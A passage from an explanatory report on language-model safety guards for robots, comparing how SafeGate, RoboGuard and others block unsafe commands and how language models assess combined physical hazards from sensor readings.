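| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot ask |

SafeGate has the best balance between authorising safe commands and blocking unsafe ones. It authorised none of the 100 unsafe commands, although with a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. It should have asked for clarification of every ambiguous command, but did so for little more than a quarter. GPT-4o on its own asked far more often, but it also queried almost half of the safe commands.

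The researchers also ran 30 scenarios in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. These scenarios are closer to non-mission hazards because the command often sounds harmless. In ten scenarios the danger came from a combination of things, in ten from missing information, and in ten from what the robot's action would leave behind. SafeGate blocked all 30, while RoboGuard authorised 28. But every scenario was hazardous, so a system that refused everything would also have scored perfectly. Trials on a physical robot produced only qualitative results.

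More basically, SafeGate's model can consider the guide dog in the aisle only if the scene description includes it. The researchers supplied that description in the benchmark, but a working robot would have to generate it from sensors that may not recognise a dog under a table. If a dog walked in after the robot had set off, SafeGate would catch the hazard only if the contract included a condition about animals or obstacles in general.

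#### Dangers in the data

A robot could also fail to recognise a danger that its sensors have detected. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five language models readings from several sensors. The models were almost always right when one reading exceeded its limit. When several readings were raised at once but each was below its limit, they scored between 0 and 0.21 on one measure and 0 and 0.59 on another. Newer models may do better than those tested, which included ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B.

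*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* tested language models, including some that can interpret images, on multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios. It concluded that current models were far from reliable enough for safe laboratory work. The paper did not test robots, but a robot that relies on such a model to interpret a room would be subject to the model's mistakes.

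The pattern in Iqbal's results is a particular concern for a café robot. A slightly wet floor, a slightly heavy tray and a child slightly closer than usual may each be within limits, so a model that checks them one at a time would let the robot continue at full speed, even if the combination is dangerous.
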